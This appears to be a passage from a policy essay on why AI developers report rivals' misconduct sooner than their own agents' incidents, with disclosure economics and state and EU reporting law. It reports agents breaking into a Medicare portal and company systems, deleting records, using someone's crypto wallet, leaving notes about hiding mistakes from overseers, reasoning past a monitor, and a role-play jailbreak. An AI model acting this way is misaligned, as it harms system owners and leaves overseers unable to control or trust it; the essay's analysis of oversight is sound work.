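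For the first 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI may not have known about the breach, which was a failure of monitoring. For the remaining 29 days, it knew but did not tell the Australian government. It may have needed some of that time to verify what the agent had done and to sort through the other cases from its review. But it also published its report on Hugging Face in that time, without revealing that another of its agents had broken into a government system.

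The way OpenAI sent the notice caused further delay. It emailed an address where members of the public can report security flaws and described the matter as a "security vulnerability", although its agent had already exploited the flaw. Services Australia first looked at the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. The agency shares the blame for that delay.

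Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September after a call with Altman. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). He announced an inquiry that would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's own security agencies had missed the breach. The messages in the parliamentary papers show that government staff had worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

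OpenAI told the government more than it told the public. In the email, it said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. Albanese later said the agent had written files to an internal server, but Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) found nothing in OpenAI's public account to support him. OpenAI had admitted to the government two weeks earlier that the agent had created at least one file. Someone who read only the two public accounts could have concluded that Albanese was exaggerating.

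It is also unclear how many Australian systems the agents approached. The headline of Hollingworth (2026), *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, refers to three other government systems that OpenAI may have compromised. OpenAI said only that it had reviewed activity involving several departments. Before the Medicare breach, the same agent tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics institute.

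OpenAI's response to the breach was open but slow. Without its review and email, Australia might never have learned what had happened. In the email, OpenAI also explained the vulnerability and offered a briefing with supporting evidence, more than it has publicly offered anyone about DeepSeek.

### OpenAI's list of 19 cases

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing a regular list of cases of misalignment, in which its models had acted in ways it did not intend. It did so after a group of outside researchers revealed on 4 September that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for such reports, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

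OpenAI published the framework, with six cases, less than two weeks later. In it, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can decide not to publish a case.

Some of the six cases are embarrassing and would have been hard for outsiders to find, so the company was evidently not trying to publish only harmless examples. In 27 instances during training, one model left notes for its future self saying that it need not be subservient to people. Another left itself notes about hiding mistakes from the people overseeing it.

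By 16 October the list had grown to 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The four newest cases all happened in June. OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September, so it apparently knew about the fourth earlier but did not publish it until October.

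In one of these incidents, on 26 June, a model in testing used someone else's cryptocurrency wallet without permission to pay for something it needed for its task. OpenAI discovered this in September, more than two months later, and published it in mid-October, two to six weeks after discovering it. Slow detection was the larger problem in this case, whereas in the incident affecting Services Australia, OpenAI's slow reporting added a month to the delay.

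OpenAI rated two of the four new cases "critical". In one, a model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI did not name the website and did not immediately answer when Forlini asked which one it was. It may have wanted to protect the site's owner, but without the name the public can't tell whether that government knew about the breach before the report appeared.

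American government websites were affected too. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. It said they had seen only public information. The same day Transluce, an AI research lab, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried a simple hack on a Department of Education website, without success. Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that Transluce had found new details about the agents' activity on the open web and taken them to OpenAI. The company says it notifies organisations when it finds that its agents may have affected their systems, but in this case outsiders had seen some of the evidence themselves.

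### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the company reviewed old tests for similar failures because OpenAI had disclosed one. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Within a day it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations during hacking tests. Claude's prompts stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

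Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations and the partner that built the tests on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents, and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached only two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic chose to disclose incidents it could probably have kept secret. Its report also came much faster than OpenAI's notice to Australia.

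But the earliest of these incidents dated from April, and Anthropic had the transcripts all along. The company admitted that it would have found the problem sooner if it had checked the test logs while the tests were running. It checked them only after a competitor's failure had become front-page news. By then, disclosing the incidents was also less damaging to Anthropic, because OpenAI had already had a worse one.

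Near the end of its July post, Anthropic listed differences between its incidents and OpenAI's. It said OpenAI's models had escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw, whereas Claude had gone through an open connection. It described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. It also said its newest model had stopped its attack once it identified the target as real.

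Six weeks later, in its assessment of 9 September, Anthropic took much of this back. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It now thought Claude had been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic reran parts of that test with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

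Anthropic also found that the newest model's decision to stop its attack, which had seemed like good news, "may have been a lucky outcome", because the model usually continued when the test was rerun from various points. Another case was also worse than Anthropic's July post had suggested. The post reported that Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

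The assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's first search had missed it, and the company found it in August while collecting transcripts for review by METR, an independent group that tests AI models. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Few companies publish a correction this unflattering when no one else has exposed the error. The assessment reports that one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. But the July account had been the public version for six weeks, while the incidents were getting the most attention.

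### The UK test, Meta and Google

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. During one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The government found the problem first, so it did not depend on the company to report it.

The incident also undermines Anthropic's original explanation for its own cases. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the British testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a misconfigured connection cannot explain what it did. As of 9 September, Anthropic still planned to analyse those transcripts but had not published findings.

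Meta's and Google's incidents became public later. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

All four developers' incidents became public within about three months of Hugging Face's announcement, although Anthropic's earliest dates from January. The most likely explanation is that the companies had not been looking closely enough, rather than that all were hiding what they knew. Anthropic's dates support this, since it found three incidents within a day once it started looking.

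### Evidence and requests in the companies' self-reports

OpenAI and Anthropic supplied far better evidence about these failures than about distillation. OpenAI's technical report gives a dated sequence of events and explains which controls failed. Anthropic published a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could analyse it. Neither company has released anything comparable about the Chinese developers it accuses.

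They also allowed outsiders to investigate. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined the behaviour of OpenAI's models and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators. By contrast, there is no public independent review of either company's account data in the distillation cases.

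Customers' privacy is a fair reason not to publish the records of suspected distillation, but it does not explain why neither company has announced an arrangement for an auditor to examine them in confidence.

Even good reports reveal nothing about the cases a company missed or chose to leave out. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an earlier collection, includes 21 incidents from the reports that Anthropic publishes with its new models and only three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference reflects how much each company had published and doesn't show that Claude was more likely to misbehave. METR warned that it could not rule out "much more severe incidents" that companies had failed to notice or report.

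The companies sometimes made requests in these reports as well. In its September assessment, Anthropic supported a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI development, arguing that alignment and security research needs time to catch up. A slowdown with binding rules would restrain its competitors too. In its first announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI invited security teams to apply for access to its models for cyber defence. It later warned that other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon have similar hacking abilities. These recommendations may be sound, but they show that a company can also use its own failure to promote a policy or a product.

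### Espionage with Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-linked group had used Claude for espionage. According to Smith (2025), the company called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack in which AI did most of the work. The report exposed a weakness in Anthropic's own product as well as a foreign adversary. The Blaze's *'Unprecedented'* describes how the attackers got past Claude's safeguards through extended role-play.

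Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and published a report on it about two months later. The company said it had investigated for ten days, during which it closed accounts, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

The admission about Claude's safeguards was damaging, but the rest of the story helped Anthropic. It supported the company's warnings about China and showed that Claude could do difficult technical work. Anthropic also argued that defenders needed the same abilities, which was a reason to buy its product. The attribution to China came from Anthropic's own investigation, as in the distillation cases.

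Anthropic took two months to publish its report on the Chinese espionage case, but only six days to publish the three failures of its own that it found in July. If it simply reported faster when the culprit was Chinese, the espionage case should have come out sooner. The comparison is imperfect, because an espionage investigation can require more secrecy and the July incidents came out when people were already discussing OpenAI's.

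The two cases differ more clearly in whether Anthropic says it told the authorities. It says it did so during the espionage investigation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers other people's misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, again says that the company shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". When Anthropic described its own three incidents in July, it listed its testing partner, the affected organisations and the operators of the software repository among those it had contacted, but did not mention any government.

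Anthropic may have told the authorities privately, or it may have thought that the victims should decide whether to involve the police. The test had also already stopped, so the authorities had no one to pursue, as they would with an espionage group. But Claude had used stolen credentials to get into a real security company's database, and the police would have wanted to know if a person had done that.

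## Why might a company report a rival sooner than itself?

A company usually gains from reporting a rival and loses from reporting itself. It can often keep quiet about its own failure without arousing suspicion if nobody outside knows about it. Some reasons for the difference are innocent, such as the time a company needs to work out what its own software did. American state law does little to change these incentives. It required none of the reports about Chinese developers, and probably few, if any, of those that OpenAI and Anthropic made about their own agents.

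### Why silence often works

In theory, a company should find it hard to hide bad news. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who can prove facts about his product or withhold them, and found that buyers assume anything he withholds is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits both with starting the study of people who can hide information but cannot lie about it.

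Suppose a product's quality is a score from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and the seller knows the score. If buyers assume a silent seller's product is average, at 50, every seller with a higher score gains by proving it. Buyers then realise that the remaining silent sellers all have products below 50, so they lower their estimate to 25. Now sellers between 25 and 50 gain by proving their scores too. This continues until buyers assume that a silent seller's product scores 0.

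By this reasoning, officials would assume the worst about an AI developer that said nothing about its failures. But the argument works only if officials know that the developer has something to tell. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that company managers can hold back information that would move their share price, such as earnings forecasts, because investors are unsure whether the managers have any. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces a good result and keeps quiet about a bad one, and buyers cannot tell whether his silence means the result was bad or inconclusive.

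The example with scores shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that a seller knows the product's score, and V the value that buyers place on a silent seller's product. Informed sellers with scores below V keep quiet, and those above V speak up. The silent group therefore consists of uninformed sellers, whose products average 50, and informed ones, whose products average V/2:

V = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (V/100) × (V/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × (V/100)]

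| Chance that the seller knows the score | Value buyers place on silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 49 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 100% | 0 |

A seller loses almost nothing by staying silent when buyers think it probably has no information. OpenAI was in that position in August 2026, when it knew that its agent had broken into an Australian Medicare portal but nobody in Australia knew.

The theory also predicts that one company's disclosure will make it harder for others to stay silent. After OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face in July 2026, officials had good reason to wonder whether other developers had had incidents too. Anthropic, Meta and Google all reported or confirmed incidents within weeks or months.

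Anthropic's case doesn't fit Dye's theory perfectly, because the company didn't know about its incidents until it searched its records. In the theory, managers either have information or they don't, but an AI developer decides how hard to look for it. A developer that never checks its test logs can truthfully tell officials that it knows of no incident.

Outsiders can sometimes show that a company held something back. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Kwon (1988) suggested watching what managers do after investors learn bad news from someone else. If the managers then reveal that things are less bad than investors feared, they probably had the information all along.

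Companies' reports about rivals are selective in a different way from their reports about themselves. A company has no reason to hide a rival's misconduct, but it also has no reason to report that a suspicious account turned out to belong to an ordinary customer. Officials therefore hear about the investigations that ended in an accusation but don't know how many ended without one.

### Claims that officials cannot check

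Unlike Milgrom's salesman, who could prove his claims, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly cannot or will not prove to the public who was behind the suspicious accounts. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation, which economists call cheap talk. A well-informed sender makes a claim, and a receiver who cannot check it decides what to do. In the model, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, but can convey more when the two sides want similar things.

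Suppose the seriousness of a copying campaign is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and officials want the strength of their response to match it. The company knows the true value and always wants a response 10 points stronger. For both sides, the harm from a wrong response grows with the square of the error. If officials believed exact figures, the company would add 10 to every one of them. The most it can credibly tell them is whether the seriousness is above or below 30:

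- If officials hear "below 30", they respond at 15, the middle of that range.
- If they hear "above 30", they respond at 65.
- A company that knows the value is exactly 30 wants a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. At any lower value it prefers the weaker response, and at any higher value the stronger one, so it has no reason to lie.

If the company wanted a response only 2 points stronger, it could credibly distinguish up to five ranges, but if it wanted one 25 or more points stronger, officials would learn nothing from its report. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) says that a sender can reveal everything when its interests and the receiver's are identical, but can convey nothing useful when they are directly opposed.

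OpenAI, Anthropic and officials in Washington all want to protect American technology, but their interests differ on how strongly to respond. The companies would benefit from penalties that might hurt American users of Chinese models or upset trade talks with Beijing. Officials can therefore give some weight to a warning that copying is widespread without relying on the details. A precise figure, such as Anthropic's 28.8 million exchanges, deserves more weight than "a great many" only to the extent that someone can check it or punish the company for inventing it.

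A company that lies to officials can be punished under the federal law on false statements, and one caught exaggerating will struggle to win their trust again. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from provable claims to lies that carry no penalty, and most of the companies' claims fall somewhere between the two.

A company that reports its own failure wants a milder response than officials do, so it has an incentive to understate the damage. But its admission that there was a failure is credible, because it is unlikely to invent one. Anthropic's account of its July incidents fits this pattern. Nobody had reason to doubt that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems, but Anthropic's first description of Claude's behaviour was more favourable than its second.

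### Help for legislators who already agree

A company may not need to convince anyone. Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already share their views, which would be a waste if they were trying to change minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain that lobbyists are helping these legislators, who care about many more issues than they have the staff and time to work on. Lobbyists supply facts, political intelligence and labour on one issue so that the legislator can do more about it. Hall and Deardorff call this help a "matching grant" because legislators also have to put in effort of their own.

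Hall and Miler later applied the idea to the oversight of government agencies, which takes legislators a lot of effort and gives them little incentive to step in. They found the pattern in the fight over the Environmental Protection Agency's 1997 proposal to tighten limits on soot and smog, most clearly among public interest groups. So businesses are not the only groups that provide this kind of help, and providing it does not imply that the information is false.

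If this theory applies to AI developers, they can be expected to send their reports to committees that already want to act, in a form the committees can use and at a time when they need it. OpenAI's letter to the House China committee and Anthropic's letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee before a hearing both fit this pattern. The recipients already took competition with China seriously.

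A company that reports its own failure helps legislators who want to regulate it, which it has no commercial reason to do. Those legislators rely on public information, as Representatives Ogles and Ramirez did when they asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures to show how a company could weigh reporting a rival against reporting itself. The company has discovered a rival's copying and, separately, a break-in by one of its own agents that nobody else has noticed. Reporting the rival would raise the chance of a policy worth $200 million to the company by 10 percentage points, an average gain of $20 million. The table gives all the effects in millions of dollars.

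| Effect | Reporting the rival | Reporting itself |
|---|---|---|
| Better chance of the policy | +20 | 0 |
| Customers won from the rival | +10 | 0 |
| Credit for openness | 0 | +6 |
| Legal liability | −2 | −10 |
| Lost trust | −3 | −20 |
| Total | +25 | −24 |

The company reports the rival. For its own break-in, it compares the $24 million cost of reporting with the cost of keeping quiet. Suppose there is a 25% chance that someone else exposes the incident. The company would then face the same $10 million of liability and lose $38 million of trust, because people would be angrier about a cover-up. Keeping quiet therefore costs 25% of $48 million, or $12 million on average. This is half the cost of reporting, so the company says nothing.

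Now add a penalty P that the company pays only if someone exposes an incident it failed to report. With q as the chance of exposure, the company reports itself if:

24 < q × (48 + P)

When the chance of exposure (q) is 25%, the penalty has to exceed $48 million for the company to report. A $60 million penalty raises the average cost of silence to $27 million, so the company reports. A $1 million penalty raises it to only $12.25 million, so the company stays silent. Even with no penalty, the company would report if the chance of exposure rose to just over 50%. In this example, auditors, whistleblowers and outside researchers encourage self-reporting more than a small fine does, because they make exposure more likely.

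The company's reputation also matters. A developer that markets itself on safety might value the credit for openness at $20 million instead of $6 million. Reporting would then cost it $10 million, less than the $12 million cost of silence, so it would come forward even without a penalty. This could be one reason Anthropic disclosed its July incidents so quickly, though it may also have thought disclosure was right.

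The same arithmetic can explain why a company delays reporting a rival. Before the rival has a successful product, few officials are interested, so a report might raise the chance of the policy by only one percentage point, worth $2 million. The company has no customers to win back, and the report still costs it $5 million in liability and lost trust, so it is $3 million better off keeping quiet. After a release like DeepSeek's R1, the same report is worth $25 million. A company that waits for this reason will appear to have discovered the copying just when the product came out.

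### Explanations that need no strategy

A company that believes Chinese developers stole from it may report them because it feels wronged, without calculating what it could gain in Washington. People who have been robbed usually call the police sooner than people who have caused an accident. If so, the company's readiness to report should not depend on whether the report helps with policy. But OpenAI was clearly the victim of the 2023 intrusion and did not take it to the FBI. It also saw itself as a victim of DeepSeek in autumn 2024, yet is not known to have told officials until after R1's release. The explanation fits Anthropic's letter about Alibaba better, because the company wrote it five days after the last exchange it had counted.

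Failures by a company's own agents can also take longer to understand. Staff have to reconstruct what an agent did over thousands of steps, decide whether it affected anyone, and find the right person to tell. A hasty report can mislead, as Anthropic's corrections in September showed. But attributing copying to a particular rival is also difficult. If complexity were the main reason for delay, companies would be slow to report copying as well, and they would give early warning of their own incidents while they continued to investigate. Anthropic notified its victims within three days of finding the July incidents, while OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare incident.

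If an agent has found a security hole in a government website, announcing it publicly could lead criminals to it before anyone has repaired it. That is a reason to delay publication, but it doesn't explain a failure to tell the website's owner or the authorities privately. The owner needs to know quickly so that it can close the hole.

Finally, companies may talk to officials about China because officials ask about it. The House China committee sought out AI companies for its DeepSeek investigation, but before July 2026 the House had no comparable inquiry into whether American companies' AI agents were breaking into other people's systems. If officials' questions explain the difference, companies should become more willing to report their own failures once they are asked. Officials can easily test this by sending every large developer the same questions about both subjects, with the same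 deadline.

### What state law requires companies to report

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Of the three laws, only California's could have applied to the incidents of 2026.

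| Rules | Who receives the report | Usual deadline | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
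| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

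All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The states also use almost the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It appears in the text of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online archive of AI legislation, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers four kinds of event:

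- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

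A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The laws apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and developers have to report only incidents involving their own models.

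California's definition was once broader. Amendments limited some of its categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The narrower definition matters more than the lower penalty, because a company pays no penalty for failing to report an incident outside the definition. In the worked example, even a $10 million penalty would have been too small to make the company report.

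### Four kinds of event under these rules

The table applies the state laws and the EU rules to the main kinds of event that companies have reported, or failed to report.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A rival copies a model through false accounts | No duty to report | Probably no duty |
| Other companies smuggle chips | No duty | No duty |
| A developer's agent breaks into an outside system | Only if the harm is extreme, or the agent also deceived its developer in a dangerous way | Probably within 5 days, if the breach is serious |
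| A hacker breaks into the developer | Only if the hacker reaches the weights and someone is hurt, or the intrusion leads to a catastrophe | Within 5 days if the hacker takes the weights; otherwise unclear |

A developer would not have to report a rival's copying of its model through distillation in any of the three states, even if it valued its loss at more than $1 billion, because the model had not attacked anyone, helped with a weapon or escaped control. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore chose when to accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba and the others, and their timing is evidence of their priorities.

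**Chip smuggling.** None of these laws requires an AI developer to report crimes in somebody else's supply chain.

An agent that breaks into a website without human supervision might be committing the kind of cyberattack the state laws mention. But the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches caused nothing like 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The deception category comes closer to applying, because OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, though in a test meant to provoke hacking rather than deception. But getting around a barrier is not the same as deceiving the person who built it, and the agents would also have to have shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. So LawAI seems right that the state laws probably did not apply.

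The model that left itself notes about hiding mistakes from its overseers fits the definition better. Even then, California would require a report only if the behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely, and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it did.

If the definition had covered the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had recorded by 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York by 15 August, the EU by 17 August and California by 27 August. It told Australia on 10 September. But these deadlines would not have guaranteed that Australia heard sooner, because the laws' incident-reporting sections require developers to notify regulators, not the owner of the affected system.

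**Intrusions into the developer.** Even if the state laws had existed in 2023, they would not have required OpenAI to report that year's intrusion, because the hacker reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. If a foreign government's spy stole the complete weights of a leading American model, the theft would not trigger the weight-theft category unless someone died or was hurt, so the developer could have no duty under these AI laws to report it. Other laws, such as those on breaches of personal data, might still apply.

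### The European rules

EU law covers more of these events. Under *Recital 115* of the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful models should track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission and national authorities. The accompanying Code of Practice gives details. It is voluntary, but its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

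The Code counts major cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, as serious incidents, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Developers have five days to report these breaches, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

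This would probably cover a serious break-in by a developer's own agent, though it is somewhat uncertain whether it covers incidents outside Europe or unreleased models. Distillation is harder to fit into the Code, because a customer who opens an account under a false name has not taken the weights or broken into the developer's computers.

European regulators should also learn more from each report. California and New York ask for the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement". Under the European Code, a developer must also explain the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days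 of resolving it.

European fines could also be large enough to change a company's decision. In the worked example, the penalty had to exceed $48 million, and a fine of 3% of annual revenue would do so for any company with revenue above $1.6 billion. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission was due to start enforcing them in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

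The Code is also meant to make reporting less damaging to the company that reports. Its signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text. They also accept that they need to keep records in advance, because evidence may disappear before a company notices an incident. Keeping records reduces one problem with a duty that begins at discovery, which is that a company can avoid it by not looking for incidents.

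### Finding incidents that companies do not report

All three state laws have the same problem, because the deadline starts only once a developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe that one occurred. OpenAI's records do not show that it knew about the Medicare breach until 54 days had passed, and none of those days would have counted toward the deadline.

Whistleblowers could help, and California protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers or violations of its law, but the New York law has no such protection, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Members of the public can also report critical incidents in all three states, so a developer could presumably report a competitor that way. However, the states promise to review only the reports that developers make about their own models, and may ignore the others.

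From 2028 Illinois will also require large developers to hire independent auditors every year. The auditors will examine how a developer carries out its published safety plan, which must cover how it identifies and responds to critical incidents. They could find that a company does not check its logs. However, the audit requirement does not mention the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section of the law.

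The public will not be able to compare the incident reports that companies file with states to the companies' accusations against Chinese developers. The states exempt these reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymous summaries, with California's due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. This secrecy may encourage companies to be frank with regulators, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether OpenAI or Anthropic has ever filed a report in California.

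Both companies supported the Illinois law. An OpenAI spokesperson told the television station WAND that clear expectations about incident reporting matter, and Anthropic welcomed the audits. This is some evidence that they don't simply want to hide their failures, especially since an audit could expose what they have missed. But the law would require little reporting from them, because its definition would exclude most of the incidents they have disclosed so far.
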